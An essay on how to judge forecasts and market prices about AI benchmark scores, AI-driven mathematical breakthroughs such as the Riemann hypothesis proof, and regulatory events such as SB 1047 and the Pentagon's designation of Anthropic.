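*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. One survey, in late 2025, asked what AI models would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

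A five-year forecast that fails within weeks may not be as bad as it looks, because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader's comment under the report points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, though not the same one, and three between them. With so few problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate from 12% to 62%. The question also counts only the highest score among many models, which is partly luck.

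Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored his own forecasts from the same panel in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had expected faster progress than most panelists did, but still underestimated it. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and models reached 53% a year before the forecast date. The outcomes for his other three forecasts were within his intervals or on course to be.

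One of those was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That implies a doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one new model. Todd's forecast of 6 hours still looked on track in October.

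Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of gains in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress leading to superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd finds that company leaders were also somewhat too optimistic.

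### A center that is too low or a range that is too narrow

A forecast of a score has a center, usually the median, and a range around it. If the center is too low, outcomes will fall above the median more than half the time. If the range is too narrow, outcomes will fall outside it too often on both sides. How to correct a low probability depends on which of these errors the crowd makes.

Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts gave nearly the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the better-informed Metaculus crowd put a 7% chance on a score above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance on one above theirs. A 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher score, so the experts' forecast was too narrow. Measured in log-odds, the distance from median to 95th percentile was about 43% greater in Steinhardt's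 forecast. He credits the difference to practice at calibration.

The superforecasters' forecasts were centered too low as well. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and Minerva had already reached 50% by the middle of 2022. They also expected slow growth in the resources that drive progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of yearly growth in spending on AI training, 6.4% to 11%, with Epoch AI's estimate of 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, spending slightly more than doubles at 11% a year and grows tenfold at 34%. The two ranges don't overlap, so if Epoch AI was right, the superforecasters' range was too narrow as well as too low. The experts' range, 5.7% to 19.5%, has the same problem.

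Participants in the 2025 survey showed neither error on benchmarks. Of the 684 intervals they gave for the five benchmarks, about 81% contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. This is limited evidence, because all the intervals for one benchmark depend on the same result, and there were only five results. Giving an interval was also optional, and those who did may have been more careful forecasters.

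### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose the top score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 20% over the past year. A crowd that extrapolates in percentage points would expect another 15-point gain and put its median forecast for next December at 35%.

Scores between 0% and 100% often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Converting the scores to log-odds turns this curve into a straight line. The rise from 5% to 20% took the log-odds from −2.94 to −1.39, a gain of 1.56. The same gain the next year would bring the log-odds to 0.17, a score of 54%. Steady progress would therefore add 34 points that year, up from 15 the year before, without any breakthrough.

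Suppose the crowd's uncertainty follows a normal distribution in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its 80% interval runs from 24% to 47%, which many people would consider cautious. Yet the crowd gives a score of 54% or more only a 2.4% chance. If the benchmark stays on its curve, commentators will report that an event with a 2.4% chance has happened.

The next table shows the probability of reaching three thresholds if the crowd changes the center of its forecast, the width or both. The wide versions double the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.8.

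| Forecast | 50% or more | 60% or more | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 35%, narrow | 6% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| Median 35%, wide | 22% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Median 54%, narrow | 67% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Median 54%, wide | 59% | 39% | 6% |

Correcting the center of the forecast raises the probability of a 60% score more than widening the range does, but either change raises it at least twentyfold. For a score of 80%, either change alone leaves the probability below 1%, while both together raise it to 6%. The trend already passes 50%, so widening the range lowers the probability of reaching that score.

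Some surprising benchmark scores reflect an abrupt jump rather than a steep but steady trend. On MATH, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.6 in the year when Minerva appeared and by only 0.8 in the next. The benchmark was new in 2021, so forecasters had almost no past scores to extrapolate, and only a wider forecast range would have helped them.

### From a trend to a probability

In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts probably beat the no-change formula but did not beat the trend formula. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who departs from the trend should have a reason, though the result doesn't prove that extrapolation works for AI benchmarks in particular.

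This evidence supports extrapolating first, then widening the range, and only then reading off the probability of reaching the threshold. People who start with the question "Will a model reach 60%?" are tempted to judge how impressive 60% sounds.

#### Choosing the trend

The extrapolation should use log-odds for percentage scores and ordinary logarithms for quantities without a ceiling, such as revenue or time horizons. The starting point can matter more than the scale. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 extrapolated the FrontierMath score, then 40.7%, to the end of 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 model had lifted the score from 2% to about 24% in one step. Counting the year's progress from 24% gives a forecast of 60%, while counting it from 2% gives 96%.

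With a standard deviation of 0.8, the chance of reaching 90% is about 1% on the slower trend and 88% on the faster one. A forecaster who can't choose between the trends should average the two probabilities, which gives about 45%. Placing the median halfway between the trends, as Todd often did, gives only 30%, because it treats a result in the middle as the most likely.

#### Choosing the width

Past errors are the best guide to how wide the range should be. The tables above contain eight forecasts of percentage scores made about a year ahead, four from Steinhardt's contest and four from the 2025 survey. Six medians were too low. In log-odds, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.84, which is why the wide version of the example used 0.8. MATH in 2022 accounts for two-thirds of the total squared error, and without it, the typical error is 0.52. A standard deviation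 between 0.5 and 0.8 is reasonable for a one-year forecast, and the higher value suits a new benchmark or one that few models have attempted. These errors come from crowd forecasts, and an extrapolated trend could do better or worse.

#### Correcting a crowd's number directly

Sometimes a reader has the crowd's probability but no past scores. An 8% chance of passing a threshold places the threshold 1.41 standard deviations above the median. If the crowd's range is too narrow by the same factor as the XPT experts' range was relative to Steinhardt's, the correct distance is 0.98 standard deviations, and the probability is about 16%. The same correction raises a 2% forecast to almost 8%. If the crowd's median is also too low, the correct probability is higher still.

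These corrections make sense for generalist crowds and for forecasts more than a few months old. The 2025 survey suggests that a recent forecast from people who follow AI closely may need no correction. None of these exercises tested real-money prices, so an 8-cent contract on a benchmark score could still be somewhat overpriced, as longshots usually are. For such a contract, an extrapolation is more useful than trying to add up two corrections that point in opposite directions.

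#### Checking the deadline and the scoring rules

Benchmark records rise in steps, when labs release models. For a deadline a month away, the trend matters less than whether a stronger model is due before then and whether anyone will test it in time. Minerva's result, for example, came out on the last day that counted in Steinhardt's contest.

The test itself can also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the same scale and that testers change their methods. An update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks rely on live web data. Results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. A contract that pays if the score reaches 20% would pay on OpenAI's result but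 not on Epoch AI's.

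## Judging forecasts of single breakthroughs

Forecasters can extend the trend in a benchmark score, but a proof of a famous conjecture has no such score to track. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

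A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had expected the problem to stay open until about 2035.

### What the 2035 forecast implied

The figure comes from a Metaculus question on when the hypothesis would be resolved, linked in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the median was in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so the crowd's real estimate in November was probably a little earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

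Commentators quoted the date, but anyone preparing for a proof needed the probability for the coming months. If the hazard rate is constant and the median is nine years away, the chance in the next year is

1 − 0.5^(1/9), or about 7.4%.

The same rate gives a 0.15% chance for the next week and about a 1% chance for the rest of 2026. The yearly figure is the fairest measure of how surprising the event was, since nobody picked that week in advance.

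Other forecasts from the previous twelve months implied similar chances. Two are from Metaculus, one is from the expert survey in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and one is a Manifold price shown in June on Coinrithm, a site that lists market prices. The Millennium problems are seven questions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. Six were still open in 2025, including the Riemann hypothesis.

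| Forecast | Published number | Implied chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis solved (November 2025, 21 forecasters) | Median December 2059 | 2% |
| Any Millennium problem solved (November 2025, 61 forecasters) | Median September 2031 | 11% |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem (late 2025) | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis (June 2026, 85 forecasters) | 41.9% before 2035 | 6% |
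| Riemann hypothesis resolved (mid-November 2026) | Median 2035 | 7% |

All five of these events happened within about a year of the forecast. They are weaker evidence against the forecast than five separate misses would be, because they all came from two results, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's solution in September of another Millennium problem.

### Why a median date isn't enough

A median nine years away is compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50% that the breakthrough happens in the next year. If forecasters see a 30% chance that some lab will finish a proof within twelve months, and otherwise expect a long wait, their median can still be nine years away. The constant-hazard figure of 7.4% is only a default for readers who know nothing else about the forecast.

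Quartiles help readers judge a forecast of a single breakthrough, if the platform publishes them. Metaculus' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) had a median of April 2042 at one point, but the crowd also gave a 25% chance to a solution by May 2030. Someone who saw only the median would have expected the problem to stay unsolved for a long time.

Sometimes even the full distribution doesn't show how likely a breakthrough is in a particular year. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the result published in a journal. In January 2025, the median of its 14 forecasters was December 2033, and they gave 39.3% to a date before 2030. A constant hazard fitted to the median would give about 32%, so they thought an early solution more likely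 than the median suggests. But the question's scale starts in 2030 and groups all earlier dates together, so the forecast doesn't show how much of the 39.3% was for 2026.

Questions with deadlines drew higher estimates. If a proof is equally likely each year until one is found, a median in the 2040s implies a 22% to 35% chance of a proof before 2035, depending on the exact year. Manifold's traders had put that chance at 41.9% a month earlier, even though their question counted only proofs by AI. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 25% chance of a proof by the deadline, or 9% to 14% a year. That market had only 16 traders, but their forecast was closer than the much-quoted date.

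The format of a question can affect the forecast as much as who is forecasting. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance that this would happen between 2025 and 2029. A nearly identical Manifold question, whose answers covered wider ranges of years, had 55% on the same period.

Language models can be further off than any of these crowds. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave a Riemann proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus median implies about 0.8% for the same window. Claude later reviewed the answer and identified its biggest mistake as ignoring the possibility that a proof already existed. The question itself was some evidence of this, because people seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved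 within 40 days unless they have a reason.

### The warnings from May to October

A base rate per calendar year stops being useful for forecasting a breakthrough when someone can run centuries' worth of attempts in a week. Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* uses a base rate of one solution in about 500 years of cumulative problem time, which gives a 9% chance of another before 2030. For a single problem, that is 0.2% a year. The calculation assumes that the effort going into each problem stays about the same, but in 2026 it didn't. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, though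 an agent-hour may be worth much less than a mathematician's hour.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first warning to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

The August result was the closest in subject to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places all of them, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Howlett in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that "there is no pathway" from these approaches to the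 hypothesis itself, so it would have been a mistake to treat 67.2% as two-thirds of a proof and extrapolate from it. The result was evidence about Claude's ability, but only weak evidence about how close the hypothesis was to being resolved.

On September 8, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, which shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with an OpenAI result announced that day and ends on November 16, when he and Claude finished a proof of a more general hypothesis. The October release was therefore a sign of general progress and also contained the result that Alpöge counts as the first step, though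 hardly anyone outside the company could have picked it out of the 722 manuscripts.

Forecasts moved only a little over these months. The July median, in the 2040s, implies an annual chance of 3% to 5%, compared with 7.4% in November. The August, September and October results all came between those two forecasts, so it isn't clear how much the crowd reacted to each one. About a month before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams also reproduces a chart showing that the price of a Polymarket contract on the hypothesis stayed low, then jumped when Alpöge made the announcement.

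Prices moved in different directions earlier in the year. In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, the price for a solution before 2027 rose from 18% in October 2025 to 29% by April 2026, even though six fewer months remained. Over roughly the same period, the price in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* fell from 5% to 3%. The passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 3.4%, so these traders seem to have learned nothing that changed their minds.

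### How far the warnings should have moved a forecast

Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster saw a 5% chance that AI was about to become able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics. Suppose also that the forecaster gave the Riemann hypothesis a 50% chance of being resolved within a year if that was true, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The overall chance would then have been about 3.5%, close to what the Metaculus median implied.

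Each new result should multiply the odds of the first possibility against the second by how many times more likely the result was under the first. For the August result, that factor is small, say 1.5. An AI solution to a Millennium problem would have been very surprising under the second possibility, so a factor of 10 is reasonable. The October release was also astonishing, but it came from the same company a month later and partly showed the same ability again, so its factor here is 3.

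| After | Chance that AI can soon solve the hardest problems | Chance of a Riemann proof within a year | Chance by December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 5% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| August 10 | 7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| September 8 | 44% | 23% | 9% |
| October 6 | 70% | 35% | 11% |

A median of 2035 implies a chance of only about 1.8% for the 86 days after October 6, a sixth of the final figure. These factors are open to hindsight bias, since anyone choosing them now knows the outcome. With a factor of 3 for Navier–Stokes instead of 10, the final chances are 21% within a year and 6% by the end of December. The December figure is still more than three times what the median implied.

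The same example shows how misleading a median date can be. The numbers in the table would put the forecaster's median after October 6 around the middle of 2028. The lower factor for Navier–Stokes would move it to around 2042, because the forecaster would still think the hardest problems were slightly more likely than not to be out of reach. So a person could see a one-in-five chance of a proof within a year and still truthfully report a later median date than the Metaculus crowd did.

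The evidence gave no good reason to single out the week of November 20, and the forecaster in the table would have given it about 1%. A company could not have got a week's notice from public information, but one planning for the following year could have made a much better forecast than 7%.

Traders can also overreact. Before the Riemann proof, a real-money market gave a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Within a week of the proof, the price was above 50%. To justify that jump, the Riemann proof would have to be at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

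The market's prices are also hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days. At that rate, the chance of one before 2028 would be about 85%, but the market priced it just above 50%. Both prices make sense only if traders thought much of the chance fell in the first few weeks. They might have thought this if they believed some lab already had a proof and was about to announce it.

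### Contracts on the prize

In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* displayed real-money Kalshi contracts on which traders gave a 3% chance of an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 33% before 2029. AI solved two of the Millennium problems within the next six months, but that alone does not show that 3% was far too low.

The forecast was probably too high. The contracts pay only if the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before considering it. No accepted solution was in that waiting period in June, so the rules made an award before 2028 close to impossible. Daily Baltic reported on December 3 that the prizes remained unclaimed, and OpenAI has said that it won't seek the one for Navier–Stokes. Kalshi's rules also exclude disproofs and counterexamples unless a market specifically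 allows them, which could cause a dispute over a result showing that solutions to the equations blow up.

Contracts that name a lab have a similar problem. Anyone who bought the 3% contract on OpenAI proving the hypothesis first lost money despite correctly expecting a proof in 2026.

### Breakthroughs that crowds overpriced

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted papers claiming that a lead-based material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the effect, and videos of small floating samples spread online. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the probability of a successful replication reached the 40s to 50s. By late August it had fallen to between 5% and 10%, because the material wasn't a superconductor.

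Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that the high prices were a mistake even at the time. The blog's author says that the smartest physicists he knew were very skeptical and that prices followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. On Manifold, superforecasters and traders high on the site's leaderboards placed the largest bets on No, while people without such records placed the largest bets on Yes. The blog's author bet only $100 on Kalshi because transferring more money took too long, and he made $30.

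The failure alone is weak evidence about what the right price was. If one person thought it was 45% and another thought 5%, the outcome should shift the odds toward the second by a factor of only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. The evidence about who was betting is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the experiments turned out. It also suggests that the error lasted because skilled traders, who were on the right side, didn't have enough money in the market to outweigh the enthusiasts.

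Differences in wording explain part of the gap between crowds. Forecasters gave a lower probability on the most popular Metaculus question, apparently because it required the first replication attempt to succeed, while questions elsewhere counted any successful attempt. When dozens of laboratories are trying, counting any success also means counting mistaken ones.

Forecasting sites also asked about mathematical breakthroughs by AI that didn't happen. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period up to the end of June 2025. A Manifold market with the same title covered the same event and resolved No. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had a deadline at the end of 2025. The table also includes the earliest deadline from the market on 129 conjectures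 and the contract on OpenAI.

| Event that did not happen | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem by June 2025 | 1% | 73 |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 | 1% | 178 |
| AI solves one of 129 major conjectures by the end of 2025 | 17% | 16 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% | 38 |

If these forecasts were correct and independent, all four events would fail to happen about 79% of the time, so these failures are no evidence that crowds overprice AI breakthroughs in general. The 17% does look too high for a period of less than three months. In October 2025, traders gave a 17% chance of a solution before 2026 and 18% before 2027, which implies only a 1.2% chance in 2026 if none came by the end of 2025. So the same few traders probably overpriced a solution in the last weeks of 2025 and badly underpriced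 one in 2026, when AI solved a long list of open problems.

### Rumored and private breakthroughs

The LK-99 claim was public before anyone had confirmed it, and people opened markets because of it. The videos that excited traders were available to everyone, so a hundred buyers might all have been relying on the same evidence. The Riemann proof, by contrast, was private until it was finished. Alpöge completed the general version on November 16 and announced it four days later, after discussing the timing with Anthropic's leadership. Public forecasters had no claim to evaluate, so they relied on how long the problem had gone unsolved.

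This suggests that crowds overestimate the chance of breakthroughs that people are talking about and underestimate the chance of those that labs are working on privately. Navier–Stokes is a second example of private work. The Metaculus median from November 2025 implied about a 9% chance that any Millennium problem would be solved by September 8, and the 88-hour project left little time for leaks. But the two proofs came within eleven weeks of each other, from the same wave of progress, and LK-99 is the only clear case of overestimation. These three cases suggest a pattern, but they are too few to estimate how much forecasts should be adjusted.

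Selection also makes these forecasts hard to judge, because private attempts that fail usually leave no trace. Claude's earlier attempt on the hypothesis became public only because it produced something else. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months before a colleague posted it on November 20. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. A trader who heard about the draft in the summer and bet on a proof by December would have won, but because of a different proof.

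Readers can judge a rumored breakthrough by how often similar claims survive checking, and specialists with no stake in the claim are a better guide to that than the market price. A steady market price is almost no evidence against a breakthrough that labs have kept private. Readers can learn more from what those labs have solved recently and how much computing power they are willing to devote to the next problem.

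The two kinds can also overlap. In September 2026, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* made a rumor public. Anyone who then bet that another Millennium problem would be solved that year was right within about two months, but the proof that settled the bet came from Anthropic, not OpenAI.

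## Judging prices on regulatory shocks

Labs can keep a proof secret until it is finished, but legislatures and courts do most of their work in public. When a bill passes, anyone can look up who decides next and by what date. Other government actions need no bill, hearing or notice, and the public may first learn of them from a social media post.

A scheduled decision is one an institution has to make through a known procedure, such as a floor vote, a governor's signature or a court ruling. Platforms usually open questions on these decisions well in advance, and forecasters can work through the remaining steps. An unscheduled act, such as an executive order, is one an official can take at any time or never. Crowds often give no probability for these acts because nobody has opened a question about them.

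### A signature deadline: SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. On September 17 he said he hadn't made up his mind, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024).

Three days later, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77% and of a signature at 17%. The other 6% was for Newsom doing neither, which would have let the bill become law without his signature. Prices on three other questions about the decision were similar, with a 75% chance of a veto on one and a 23% to 26% chance of the bill becoming law on the other two. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

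The 6% outcome shows why it helps to check what happens if nobody acts. A week without action can favor either side, because an unsigned bill in California usually becomes law, while a bill in Congress dies if the two chambers never vote on it.

Time passing was not in itself a reason to lower the 77%, just as it wouldn't be before a board vote on a known date. Governors often leave contested bills until the end, so five quiet days were almost no evidence that Newsom would sign.

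### How often bills become law

MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2024, of which 90 (13%) had become law by the time of the veto. Most of the others failed before reaching a governor. California governors usually veto about 15% of the bills that reach them. A typical AI bill therefore has about a 13% chance of becoming law when it is introduced and about an 85% chance once it has passed both chambers. A forecaster who applies the 13% rate to a bill that has already passed both chambers will greatly underestimate its chances.

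SB 1047 shows how far a price can reasonably differ from its base rate. The forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* took place when traders put the chance of a veto at about 50%. One participant accepted that 15% might be too low for this bill, but had seen no evidence for a higher figure other than the Manifold price.

In odds, 15% is 0.18 to 1 and 50% is 1 to 1. To move from 15% to 50%, a trader needs evidence that is 5.7 times as likely if Newsom is going to veto the bill as if he isn't. To move from 15% to 77%, the evidence must be 19 times as likely. The public evidence would have to be very strong to justify that, but some of it was unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had come out against the bill, and another participant believed that she had never before opposed a state bill written by a California Democrat.

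The 15% veto rate also covers every bill, including hundreds that nobody opposed. If governors veto 40% (an invented figure) of the bills that a major industry fights in public, the odds of a veto have to rise by a factor of 5, rather than 19, to reach a probability of 77%. People open markets on contested bills, so moving a market price toward the average veto rate would often make it less accurate.

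The average did better on a less contested bill, SB 942, which required tools for detecting AI-generated content. The page that showed the 77% also listed SB 942 at 61% to become law. Newsom signed it the same month, as the 85% base rate would have suggested.

A question about whether any law on a subject will pass needs a different base rate from a question about one bill. Roughly 2% of the bills introduced in Congress become law. If ten bills each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 18%. Real bills on one subject compete for the same votes and committee time, so the right figure is lower. Value The Markets' *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* reports a 13% price in mid-2026 on federal AI safety legislation. This price is several times the rate for a single bill, but that alone doesn't make it absurd.

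The same difference matters for state laws. In June 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put the chance at 47%, and traders in a related question put the chance of a New York AI safety bill at 24%. Both states enacted one, California in September and New York in December. Only about a dozen people had traded the California question by June, and New York's legislature passed its bill within days of the 24% price. A reader who had checked the legislature's calendar could probably have made a better forecast for New York.

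### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that senators removed the ban on July 1 during an all-night session, although White House technology advisers had supported the ban.

Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* drew 61 traders and resolved No. Their last price before the vote is unknown, so we can't tell from this market whether the result surprised them. A reader would also have expected No from base rates alone, since the provision had to survive the Senate's budget rules, a floor vote and final passage within about two months.

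One trader's comment shows that a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. The trader argued that the ban could pass only if the Senate in effect ended the filibuster, because budget bills need just a simple majority but can't include policy unrelated to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian allowed it. That removed the obstacle the trader had considered decisive, but senators turned against the ban and it failed.

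EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recounts that a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn was reported on June 30, but that by the end of the day she was leading the effort to remove the ban. So the result may have been in real doubt the day before the vote. The final margin doesn't rule this out, because senators often join the winning side once they can see which it is, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban he had rewritten.

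### An act without a date: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to allow every lawful use. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defense contracts. It had never before given that label to an American company.

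The law set no dates for forecasters to watch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* explains that the most likely legal basis let the Pentagon exclude a company from certain contracts without notice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written after the threat became public, says that nobody would have considered such a use of the law a week earlier. A forecasting question about it would have seemed odd in January.

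On February 17, Stratfor's *Anthropic's Rupture With the Pentagon Would Ripple Across U.S. Business Community* (2026) cited a news report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was "close" to designating Anthropic. The following Tuesday, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to grant unrestricted access. If it refused, he threatened to cancel its $200 million contract and either designate the company or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to produce what it needs for national defense. Anthropic refused on Thursday, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media thirteen minutes after the deadline.

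Forecasters therefore had about ten days to anticipate the event, including four with a deadline. At least one market, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026), was open by February 23, but how it priced a designation before Hegseth's announcement is unknown. A reader commenting on Wildeford's article, published on the day of the deadline, asked for the probability of each outcome and noted that none of the coverage gave any.

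A lack of precedent would have justified a low probability in January, but not a tiny one. The Pentagon's power to exclude risky suppliers dates from 2011. No American company was designated in the fifteen years that followed, but that record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 18%. The chance for one named company was much lower, which is one reason platforms don't list such questions. They would need a separate contract for each combination of power and company, and nearly all of those contracts would expire worthless.

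### Would the designation last?

Once the designation was public, forecasters could take into account specific courts, judges and hearing dates, and several crowds estimated how likely it was to survive. A few days after Hegseth's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported a 28% chance that the designation would stand. On March 12, the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance that it would still be in force on May 1.

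*Anthropic vs USG* examines the Metaculus question. Its author, whom Metaculus was paying to challenge the crowd's forecasts, first built a simulation that gave 14%, and suggested that most forecasters hadn't thought hard about the steps involved. The government had made two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, one in California and one in Washington. The simulation wrongly assumed that either court could block both. The corrected version gave 43%, and the author conceded that the crowd had been closer.

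In the corrected version, the California judge had an 83% chance of granting relief and, if she did, a 45% chance of extending it to the second law. The chance that she would block one designation and leave the other in place was therefore about 46% (0.83 × 0.55). This is roughly what happened. She granted an injunction in March, the Washington court refused an emergency request on April 8, and Anthropic stayed on the list.

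The choice of precedents also mattered a great deal here. Of 133 companies that the Pentagon had put on its lists of Chinese military companies, three (about 2%) came off through the courts or while a lawsuit was pending. But only four had asked a court for an emergency order, and all three whose requests had been resolved by then came off. Three successes in three cases are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Anthropic clearly belonged with the companies that fought their listings, though unlike it, none of them had been fighting over two laws in two courts.

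Later forecasts also favored Anthropic. Nine traders in Manifold's *Will the DC Circuit rule for Anthropic on the merits* put the chance of a favorable ruling by August 31 at 55%. The Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That was after the deadline, so the question would have resolved No even if Anthropic had won.

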